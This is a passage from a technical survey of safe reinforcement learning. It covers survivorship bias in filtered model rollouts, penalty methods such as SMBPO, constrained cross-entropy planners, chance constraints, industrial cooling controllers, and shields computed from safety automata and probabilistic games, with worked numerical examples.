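The remedy is to keep each crash in the batch, with its true return or a penalty, and include it in the baseline. Current algorithms don't always do this. The 2026 paper *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes GFPO, which filters a language model's answers by length or efficiency and computes the baseline only from those it keeps. This may be acceptable for reducing verbosity, which is the paper's topic. GFPO always keeps a fixed number of answers, so the equations above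 don't apply to it exactly, but filtering out crashes the same way would remove the evidence that the policy should avoid them.

### Published accounts of the bias

The closest published account concerns return-conditioned policies. These policies learn from recorded trajectories which action usually preceded a given return, and at run time the user requests a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this fails when outcomes depend on chance. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. Among the trajectories with a reward of 1, two thirds took the certain action and one third took a random one whose mean reward is −2.5. A policy that imitates those trajectories gets an average reward of −0.17, however much data it has. In their experiment, Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned policy, scored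 about zero on this task, where the best possible score is 1.

Paster and colleagues explain that selecting trajectories by outcome gives the data unrealistic dynamics, in which the gambler always wins. They instead group trajectories so that group membership does not depend on luck, and label each trajectory with its group's average return. This method scored 1.0. A trajectory filter could apply the same idea by simulating each action sequence many times and judging it by how often it fails. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites earlier counterexamples in which related methods that learn while acting can diverge.

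Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found a similar bias in trajectories that are cut short. They studied a method that trains robots to reach goals by treating the states a robot later reached as examples of success. If the robot falls, the method uses only the states before the fall and rescales their weights to add up to 1. An action that takes the robot to its goal and then straight into a fall can therefore score as well as one that lets it stay at the goal.

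Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the survival mass, which is 1 − γ^L for a trajectory that fails after L steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.10 for a robot that falls after 10 steps and 0.87 for one that falls after 200. Rescaling divides by the survival mass, which multiplies the short trajectory's weight by about 10 and the long one's by only 1.15. Early in training, when most trajectories are short, this can leave the robot stuck learning from its own falls.

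They corrected this by weighting each trajectory by its survival mass and adding the logarithm of the predicted survival mass to each action's score. Mean survival time rose on all twelve simulated tasks. On the hardest humanoid pitfall task for which they report figures, time at the goal rose from 8 to 474 steps out of 1,000. Most of the improvement came from the second correction, because it makes the policy take survival into account when choosing an action. On five tasks, the robots reached the goal in fewer of the episodes than before, although they stayed there longer.

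### When dropping does no harm

If the environment and the model are both deterministic, a sequence of actions either always violates the constraint or never does. Dropping trajectories that violate it then removes only unsafe sequences, and the best surviving sequence is safe. Paster and colleagues note that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. A learned ensemble, however, draws each next state at random from a bell curve, so survivorship bias can appear in its rollouts even when the real environment has no randomness.

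Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained by conditioning on an outcome achieves that outcome reliably only if the conditioning leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. A filter that drops only unlucky outcomes changes these probabilities in the training data. It can still preserve the ranking of actions if every action carries the same risk, because it then removes the same share of each action's outcomes.

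Removing crashed trajectories misleads a policy that maximises reward, but it makes a policy that imitates the remaining trajectories safer. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating the actions on successful trajectories never lowers the success rate. Suppose success means not crashing, and the policy starts by choosing a risky action half the time and a safe action otherwise. Half the risky trajectories crash and none of the safe ones do, so the crash rate is 25%. Removing the crashed trajectories leaves one risky trajectory for every two safe ones, so the imitator chooses the risky action a third of the time and its crash rate falls to 17%. Another round lowers it to 10%.

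The improvement can be very small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one. The guarantee also no longer holds if the definition of success differs from the real objective. Many methods imitate only trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the only trajectories kept in the earlier example are those where the risk paid off, so the imitator takes the risk every time. Russo shows the same effect in a simulated choice among 100 actions, where moderate thresholds help but very high ones favour actions with highly variable returns and poor averages.

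Russo instead scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each trajectory with a probability equal to its return. In the example, this filter keeps 60% of safe trajectories and 50% of risky ones (all of the wins and none of the crashes). One round lowers the probability of the risky action from 50% to 45%, so the policy improves, but slowly.

### Dropping rollouts because the model is unreliable

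A filter can also drop a rollout that is probably inaccurate, whether or not it contains a violation. Liu, Peng and colleagues presented such a filter in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026). They built it on DreamerV3, the latent model described earlier, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five small networks that predict the encoding of the next image.

Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold would penalise every late step. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the disagreement at each step t of the rollout. They apply two tests:

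1. Flag a state if its disagreement exceeds μ_t + 2σ_t.
2. Drop the rollout if at least 25% of its states have flags.

The second test lets a rollout pass briefly through unfamiliar states. The method also gives the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so that it collects data where the model is weak.

On a highway task in the driving simulator CARLA, after 100,000 training steps, the method earned a reward of 476 and drove the car 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for plain DreamerV3. On six simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Filtering alone and the exploration bonus alone each beat DreamerV3 on the driving task, so the filter contributed to the gain. Per-step thresholds did better than thresholds pooled over the whole rollout.

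Safety did not clearly improve. The CARLA measure of crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064. If that measure adds up over an episode, the longer drives explain the increase, because both methods average about 6 per metre. The car steered and braked less than under DreamerV3, which Liu and colleagues interpret as more stable control. The method has no safety constraint, and its exploration bonus rewards the agent for entering unfamiliar states.

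This kind of filter can also reintroduce survivorship bias. If crashes are rare in the training data, the networks may disagree most on rollouts that end in one. Dropping those rollouts removes unreliable predictions, but also removes the policy's warning about crashes. Dyna-SAuR, described earlier, avoids this by ending an uncertain rollout with the same −100 it gives for a failure, so the policy learns to stay where the model is reliable.

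The filter also depends on disagreement rising when a rollout goes wrong. In Dreamer-type models it may not, because rollouts can drift back to familiar latent states, as described earlier. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that these models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the real simulator, so a filter based on disagreement can keep rollouts that are both wrong and too optimistic. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed high as errors grew in an ensemble that predicts physical state variables directly, so such a filter is more likely to work there.

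### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

Thomas and colleagues developed the best-known version of cutting with a penalty in 2021. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), uses the penalty C introduced earlier. The theory behind it makes four assumptions:

- An engineer can specify the unsafe states.
- The environment is deterministic.
- From any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H steps, whatever the agent does.
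- The model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one.

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. The discounted total is

[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe for ever, and at worst earns r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action always wins if the first total is below the second. Rearranging gives the condition stated earlier:

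C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. C is a penalty for every step after a violation, but in practice the algorithm ends the rollout at the violation and applies the whole sum, C/(1 − γ), at once. This total must exceed about 11 for H = 10 and 173 for H = 100, while the maximum possible return is 100.

#### Pessimism in the proof

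The penalty works only if the agent can tell which actions lead to violations, and an imperfect model may be wrong about that. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst. Ordinary value learning sets the value Q(s, a) of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Their "Bellmin" operator uses the worst next state in the model's predicted set T̂(s, a):

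Q(s, a) ← r̃(s, a) + γ min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r̃ is the reward with the penalty included. Applying the update repeatedly converges to unique values. These never exceed the true values, because the predicted set of next states always contains the true one. If any action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe, since every unsafe action has a value below that threshold. Far from the data, the predicted set may have to be so large that no action reaches the threshold, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee a safe action.

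The practical algorithm averages the value targets across the ensemble instead of taking the pessimistic minimum, because Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better. They suspect that taking the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration.

Averaging the networks' predictions instead of taking the minimum can change which action the policy prefers. Suppose four of five networks predict that an action leads to a state worth 50, and the fifth predicts a crash worth −11. The average is 37.8, so averaging favours the action that might crash over a cautious alternative worth 30. The proof's rule uses the minimum, −11, and rejects that action. The safety theorem therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested.

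#### The four experiments

The tests used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The safety rule was that the cheetah's head must not touch the ground and the other robots must not fall. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual reward for staying upright because it would have revealed part of this rule. They used ten-step rollouts because these worked slightly better than five-step ones.

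The experiments compared SMBPO with four model-free safety methods and with the same model-based learner without a penalty. The learner without a penalty was about as sample-efficient as SMBPO but committed more safety violations, which suggests that the penalty itself contributes to safety. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but made reward grow more slowly.

SMBPO starts by collecting data with a random policy, so it can commit safety violations before it has a model. Its penalty formula also depends on the true value of H, the maximum number of steps before an inevitable violation occurs, which nobody knows for a humanoid. If the robot can stumble for more than ten steps before an inevitable fall, a penalty calculated for ten steps may be too small.

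In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a version for environments with randomness, but report no experiments on it. They call an action irrecoverable if the risk of a violation is at least p even under the best later behaviour, and they assume that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on C divides by qγ^H − p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, which makes the divisor negative. For rewards from 0 to 1, no penalty then satisfies the original inequality, because raising C also lowers the value of acceptable actions, which may carry a risk of almost p themselves. A penalty can separate acceptable from irrecoverable actions only if there is a clear gap between their risks.

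### Penalties and pessimism since 2021

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out a penalty for random environments in which the agent must reach a goal and there is no discounting. Their aim is a policy that makes the probability of a violation as small as possible, since zero may be out of reach. The penalty they derive is at least

(r_max − r_min) × D / κ

D is the longest expected time to the end of a task. κ, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. If rewards span a range of 1 and D is 20, the penalty is 20 when κ is 1 and 40 when κ is 0.5. In a small grid world with lava, penalties well above the necessary level slowed learning. The algorithm doesn't need D or κ in advance. It estimates the penalty from the highest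 and lowest values the agent has learned so far, so the agent may have to enter unsafe states before the penalty is large enough.

Other researchers kept the limit on expected cost and used the model so that they would need less real data. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real samples, and violated constraints about as often as those methods did. According to *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022), they shortened rollouts when model errors were likely to accumulate. The 2022 paper's own method estimates how much uncertainty the model adds to each safety value, and trains the policy to be safe despite it.

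The pessimism that SMBPO left out of its practical algorithm has since become common. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent model-based methods typically tighten their constraints where the model is uncertain and add a separate bonus for exploration. The bonus gives the agent a reason to explore while it remains cautious about safety, which addresses the problem that led Thomas and colleagues to average instead of using pessimism.

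*SafeDojo* (2026) extends training inside a model to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its world model predicts video. SafeDojo learns from data what counts as unsafe, whereas SMBPO needs an engineer to define the unsafe states. SafeDojo can therefore be used where nobody can write the constraint as a formula, but its learned safety signal can wrongly label unsafe states as safe.

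## Choosing among candidate plans under constraints

A planner applies the constraint while the agent is acting. At every step, it simulates many sequences of actions and discards those that violate the constraint. The agent then executes only the first action of the most rewarding sequence left.

Dropping crashed rollouts before training creates survivorship bias, which can make a policy take more risks. A planner avoids this bias if it evaluates each action sequence by all its possible outcomes. But if the model is stochastic and the planner simulates each sequence only once, the bias returns because a risky sequence can pass by chance.

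Random sampling wastes most of the computation. A 15-step plan for a car with steering and brakes consists of 30 numbers, and most random choices make the car jerk about. Planners therefore usually sample in rounds, using the results of each round to decide where to sample next.

### The constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best few (the elites), and draws the next batch from around them. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a constraint. They used it to search for the parameters of a policy, but later planners apply the same procedure to sequences of actions:

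1. Start with a bell curve for each action in the plan, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Draw N plans from these curves, and simulate each one to predict its reward and its cost.
3. Call a plan feasible if its predicted cost is at most d.
4. If at least k plans are feasible, keep the k feasible plans with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep the k plans with the lowest predicted cost, whatever their reward.
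5. Set μ and σ to the mean and standard deviation of the plans kept, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the first action of the resulting plan.

The second rule in step 4 lets the search start even when every candidate plan violates the constraints. The search moves towards plans that come closer to satisfying the constraints until it finds some feasible ones, and only then starts to improve the reward. In Wen and Topcu's experiments, the method always ended with a feasible policy, even when it started from an infeasible one, while the policy-gradient methods they tested failed to find strictly feasible policies.

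If no plan is feasible even in the last round, the agent executes one that is predicted to violate the constraint. Which plan it executes then depends heavily on how cost is defined. For the car that is 9 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s, every plan ends in a collision. If any collision has a cost of 1, all plans tie, and the cost gives the planner no basis for choosing to brake. If the cost is the speed at impact, the planner selects full braking, which reduces that speed from 10 m/s to about 3 m/s.

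Candidate plans also need to be ranked when there are several constraints. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks them first by the number of constraints they violate and then by the total size of the violations. A plan that violates one constraint badly therefore ranks above one that violates two slightly, so this order suits constraints of similar importance.

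### Discarding compared with penalising

A planner could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward of each violating plan. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. All the planners used the same kind of learned ensemble and a learned classifier of unsafe states. The classifier needed special care because violations were so rare in the data that one that labeled every state safe would be right most of the time.

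The table gives the average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, over three runs.

| Task | Discarding | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The discarding planner earned slightly less reward, because the quickest route to a goal often runs through a hazard.

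Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens near a hazard. Their planner draws 500 plans per round and keeps up to 12. If only four are safe, the penalty method fills the other eight places with unsafe plans, which pull the next round's mean towards the hazard. The discarding planner updates its mean from the four safe plans alone. This is stricter than Wen and Topcu's rule, which would fill the eight places with the plans that violate the safety constraint least. But if only one plan passes the stricter rule, the standard deviation falls to zero and the search ends at that plan, even if the model's prediction that it was safe is wrong.

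The computation is considerable. With up to eight rounds, a horizon of eight steps and four networks, one decision can take 128,000 network predictions.

### SafeDreamer and the choice of threshold

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained cross-entropy planning to robots that see through cameras. It builds on DreamerV3 and plans 15 steps ahead with 500 samples and six rounds. The planner averages the predicted cost per step, multiplies it by the episode length, and compares the result with a limit of 2. For a 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan can therefore have a total predicted cost of at most 0.03.

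The learned cost model outputs small positive numbers even in completely safe states, so a cost limit of zero might rule out every plan, even for a robot that should never hit anything. Huang and colleagues found that a limit of 2 consistently led to nearly zero real cost in the camera tasks.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy inside the same model so that the robot could act without planning. The policy earned about as much reward as earlier model-based methods, with 94.3% less cost. The planner earned more reward than the policy in a task with moving obstacles but did worse at pushing a box, where the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box. They suspect that the planner missed this strategy because its samples were too few and too short.

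Latyshev and colleagues argue that any fixed threshold causes problems. In their tests, a low threshold stopped the agent from exploring, while raising it steeply increased violations. Counting only the costs within a short horizon is also misleading, because with a three-step horizon and a limit of one violation per plan, a 200-step episode could contain about 70 violations.

SPOWL trains a safe policy and uses it to judge candidate plans. The planner simulates action sequences from the policy and keeps only plans that match or beat their average on both predicted reward and predicted cost. If no plan does, it uses the policy's sequences. Before acting, the agent compares the planned action with the policy's action and executes the planned one only if its estimated long-term reward is at least as high and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. The planner supplied over 60% of the actions.

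The table shows the reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps. TD-MPC2 is a planner with no safety constraint.

| Task | SPOWL reward / cost | SafeDreamer reward / cost | TD-MPC2 reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point Goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point Button 1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

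SafeDreamer had the lower cost in five of the seven tasks tested, but in most of those it barely moved towards the goal. The comparison may not show SafeDreamer at its best because it used sensor readings instead of camera images. SPOWL's threshold depends on how safe the policy already is, so the threshold is loose when the policy is unsafe early in training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur during this phase.

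### Limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation to stay below a chosen ε. If the model predicts a bell curve for the car's final distance from the obstacle, the planner can turn this requirement into a safety margin:

mean distance ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × standard deviation

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, an ε of 1% requires a mean distance of 1.16 metres, and an ε of 0.1% requires 1.55 metres.

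*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam et al., 2021) extends this to a safe region with r boundaries by allowing each boundary a violation probability of ε/r. With four boundaries and an ε of 1%, the margin grows to 1.40 metres. Without the formula, the planner would need about 300 violation-free rollouts of every plan to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

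The limit applies to each step, so the risk adds up over training. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with a per-step limit of ε, the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps is at most εT. For a million steps at a limit of 0.1%, that is 1,000 unsafe states. They did better in practice by shrinking the safe region slightly, which left room to recover from a bad action. If no plan meets the constraints, their planner relaxes them and penalises plans by how far they exceed the original limits. A simulated quadrotor then completed a million training steps without a violation.

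That result depends on the model being linear and exactly right. The only randomness in the calculation comes from the agent's choice of action, so ε doesn't cover errors in the model. To cover them, a designer has to include the model's uncertainty in the standard deviation, and the margin will still be too small if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

### Cooling Google's data centres and other buildings

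*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best ones against constraints written by the operators. The local control system then checked them against its own constraints. Operators could take over at any time, and a violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state.

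Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which meant giving up some possible savings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in far more detail a similar algorithm that DeepMind and Google tested in two other facilities. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as reinforcement learning, but not the data-centre system, because it found no public primary source that settles whether that system used it.) The planner considered up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on the actions themselves, which it could check exactly, and 24 on future sensor readings, which it had to predict.

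An ensemble gave a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each predicted quantity. The planner discarded an action unless μ + ασ stayed within the limit, where α sets the degree of caution. The networks predicted the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes directly rather than step by step, so errors could not compound from one step to the next. Luo and colleagues chose a filter over penalties partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

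In three-month trials, the system used 9% less energy than the existing controllers at a university and 13% less at a mixed-use building. It met the sensor constraints about as often as they did. Sometimes no action passed the filter, and the engineers found that the constraints contradicted each other. According to the survey, the agent hands control back to the existing controller when it has no safe action.

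The training data caused a less obvious failure. The old controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its actions, so the networks learned to predict from the state alone. Their predictions fitted the data well but were useless for planning, since a model that ignores actions will pass every candidate or reject them all. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. They fixed it by selecting the networks' inputs more carefully and training only on data from the new system, which had used more varied actions.

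### Letting people judge simulated trajectories

Some constraints are easier to recognise than to write down, so DeepMind's *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) uses human judgements of simulated trajectories. A person first explores the environment while avoiding its unsafe parts. The recordings are used to train a model that generates videos of random trajectories, including unsafe ones. People then sketch a curve showing how good or bad each moment is, and these sketches are used to train a reward model. The cycle repeats until a person considers the reward model good enough, and the agent then uses it to plan.

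The agent can therefore learn what to avoid without anyone causing a real accident. But the model has to predict accidents after training only on safe behaviour. Its predictions can be wrong, as when the toy car jumped to a safe spot in Seo and colleagues' simulation. A person watching that video would correctly label it safe, so the reward model would learn that driving into the forbidden region is fine.

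### How selection exploits model error

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 candidate plans, 500 of them unsafe, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each unsafe plan. On average, five unsafe plans pass. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward among those that passed, and breaking the rule often increases reward, for example when the shortest route crosses a hazard. If every unsafe plan has a higher predicted reward than every safe one, the planner will choose an unsafe plan 99.3% of the time, even though the model classifies 99% of unsafe plans correctly. If it chose at random among the plans that passed, it would pick an unsafe one only about 1% of the time.

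Real errors are rarely independent, because a model that misjudges one route past an obstacle will probably misjudge similar routes. In the extreme case, it passes all 500 unsafe plans or none. An unsafe plan then gets through in only 1% of situations, but replanning doesn't help, because the model makes the same error at the next decision. When errors are less correlated, replanning offers some protection because the agent executes only one action before checking again, but a later check must detect the error before the agent reaches a state it can't recover from.

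Cross-entropy search can make the problem worse. A false-safe plan with a high reward becomes an elite, so the next round samples more plans near it, where the model is likely to be wrong in the same way. The error rate can therefore be much higher on the plans the agent executes than on random plans, so testers should measure it on the plans the planner selects.

### What the remedies cost

The planner can use a pessimistic cost estimate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues discard a plan if any network in the ensemble predicts a violation. This also discards some safe plans, nearly 10% of them if each of five networks independently flags 2% by mistake. Pessimism also fails when all the networks share the same error, as in the earlier example of ice.

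Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add κ times the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. A large enough penalty guarantees safety in small, finite environments, but they found it so cautious that there might be no feasible solution. They therefore adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + α(real cost − cost limit)

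Here α sets the size of the adjustment. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian broke it in 108 of 1,000 and earned about the same reward. Fixed values of κ did worse, as the agent often violated the constraint at 0 or 0.1 and hardly learned the task at 10. However, the method adjusts κ using real experience, so κ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In a racing task that prohibited skidding, Ma and colleagues' agent still skidded in about 93 of 200 training episodes.

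The designer can also add a margin by enlarging the unsafe region, or consider fewer candidates. The table shows the probability that at least one unsafe plan passes when half the candidates are unsafe and errors are independent. The right-hand column assumes a margin that makes each unsafe plan a hundred times less likely to pass.

| Candidates | 1% of unsafe plans pass | 0.01% of unsafe plans pass |
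|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |

A safety margin closes off narrow gaps that the agent could have used safely, and a wide margin may leave no route to the goal. Considering fewer candidates saves computation but makes good plans harder to find, and when few plans are safe, it can leave the planner with no safe option. If only 1% of plans are safe, a planner that draws 10 at random will find no safe plan about 90% of the time and have to fall back on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

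## Computing a shield from a known model

A planner tests a sample of plans at every step. If the model has few enough states, a program can instead examine every state and action before the agent starts, and store the permitted actions in a table. The shield then only has to look up each action the task policy proposes. Its guarantee covers every sequence of events possible in the model, including rare ones a sample would miss.

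### From a rule to an automaton

A shield of this kind needs a rule whose violations can be detected in finite time. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines such rules, called safety properties, using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of observations that breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that violates it begins with a bad prefix.

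"The drone never hits a building" is a safety property, because a collision completes a bad prefix. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because it is violated if the drone has not arrived when the 30 minutes run out. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, which no finite flight can violate, because a drone that has not arrived could still arrive later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can block actions that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery. Deciding when the shield should force the drone to set off is harder, because the drone might have set off by itself a little later.

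Engineers often write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For example, G(warning → X charger) means that whenever the battery warning is on, the drone must be at a charger at the next step. To express only safety properties, Goodall and colleagues leave out the operators "eventually" and "until", and allow "not" only in front of single facts.

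Every formula of this restricted kind has a matching finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one observation at a time and detects bad prefixes. The automaton for the battery rule has three states:

| Automaton state | Next observation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No warning | Clear |
| Clear | Warning | Due |
| Due | At a charger, no warning | Clear |
| Due | At a charger, warning still on | Due |
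| Due | Not at a charger | Broken |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

The program runs this automaton alongside the model by pairing their states. Suppose the automaton is in Due and the drone flies towards the charger, but the wind blows it off course 30% of the time. If the warning turns off at the charger, this action leads to (charger, Clear) with probability 0.7 and to (elsewhere, Broken) with probability 0.3. The probability of breaking the rule is then the probability of reaching a pair that contains Broken. Each pair holds all the history that the rule depends on, so the program can treat even a complicated rule as a set of states to avoid.

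Adding the automaton can multiply the model's number of states by the automaton's size. For example, in a submarine game used in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton for that one rule has 31 states.

### The safety game

An absolute shield has to work whatever the environment does, so the program treats the environment as an opponent and considers every possible outcome, regardless of its probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a drone in the wind, but a smaller grid is enough to show the method.

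The drone flies on a grid with columns 1 to 4 and rows A to D. A building fills cells 4A, 4B and 4C. Row D lies beyond the building, so a drone that reaches it is safe. The drone can fly one cell north or one cell east, and a gust can turn either move into a diagonal one to the north-east. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states, here the three building cells.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can push it into the set.
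3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The first round adds 3A and 3B, because from either cell, flying east hits the building and a gust can turn a flight north into a collision. This round doesn't add 3C, because flying north from there leads to 3D or 4D, both beyond the building. The second round adds 2A, because flying north can end in 3B and flying east ends in 3A or 3B. The third round adds nothing.

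| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | Past the building | Past the building | Past the building | Past the building |
| Row C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Building |
| Row B | Safe | Safe | Dangerous (round 1) | Building |
| Row A | Safe | Dangerous (round 2) | Dangerous (round 1) | Building |

The safe cells form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the drone inside the region or takes it past the building, whatever the wind does. The shield permits exactly those actions. It permits both directions in 1B but only north in 1A, because flying east from there leads to 2A. For the braking car described earlier, the winning region is the set of states with speed at most √(2bd).

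No shield could provide absolute safety better than this one. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, it makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. But it treats a gust that occurs once in a million flights the same as one that occurs every minute. If the drone starts in a dangerous cell, no absolute shield exists, and the designer has to accept some risk.

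### Adding probabilities

Suppose a gust occurs on 10% of moves. Let x_h(s) be the lowest possible probability of a crash within h steps of state s, which the agent achieves by flying as safely as it can. In the building, x is 1. Everywhere else, x₀ is 0, because no steps remain. The other values follow from

risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · x_(h−1)(s′)

x_h(s) = min over a of risk_h(s, a)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The shield permits action a if risk_h(s, a) is at most a threshold ε.

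In 3B, flying north leads to 3C with probability 0.9 and into the building with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.1. In 3A, flying north leads to 3B with probability 0.9 and into the building otherwise, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. In 2A, flying north usually leads to 2B, which has no risk, and with probability 0.1 to 3B, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table uses a horizon of five steps, which is long enough for any flight from 1A to pass the building or crash. Both actions have no risk in the three cells the table leaves out.

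| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Absolute shield permits | Shield with ε = 0.05 permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.009 | North | North and east |
| 2A | 0.01 | 0.181 | Nothing | North |
| 2B | 0 | 0.09 | North | North |
| 3A | 0.19 | 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3B | 0.1 | 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3C | 0 | 0.9 | North | North |

The absolute shield treats 2A and 3A alike, although a careful drone is 19 times more likely to crash from 3A than from 2A. The probabilistic shield lets the drone use 2A. If no action passes the test, as in 3A, the shield needs a fallback, such as the least risky action or an emergency landing.

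The shield's decisions also depend on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, flying north from 3A appears to carry a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.15 would wrongly permit it. With an unlimited horizon, a small risk that recurs at every step makes a crash certain in the long run, so the shield blocks almost as much as an absolute one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

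Some tasks have an unlimited horizon, so the program needs a rule for when to stop repeating the calculation. Stopping early underestimates the risk, and an underestimate can't guarantee safety. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore run a second calculation that approaches the true risk from above. They stop when the two results are close and use the higher one.

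These calculations assume that the designer knows the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that using estimated probabilities can invalidate the guarantee. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study when to recompute the shield as the estimates improve.

### Why small risks add up

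As with the planner's chance constraint, a threshold on each action's risk does not limit the total risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions. Action A has no risk, and action B causes a crash 10% of the time. The probability of a crash within four steps must not exceed 10%.

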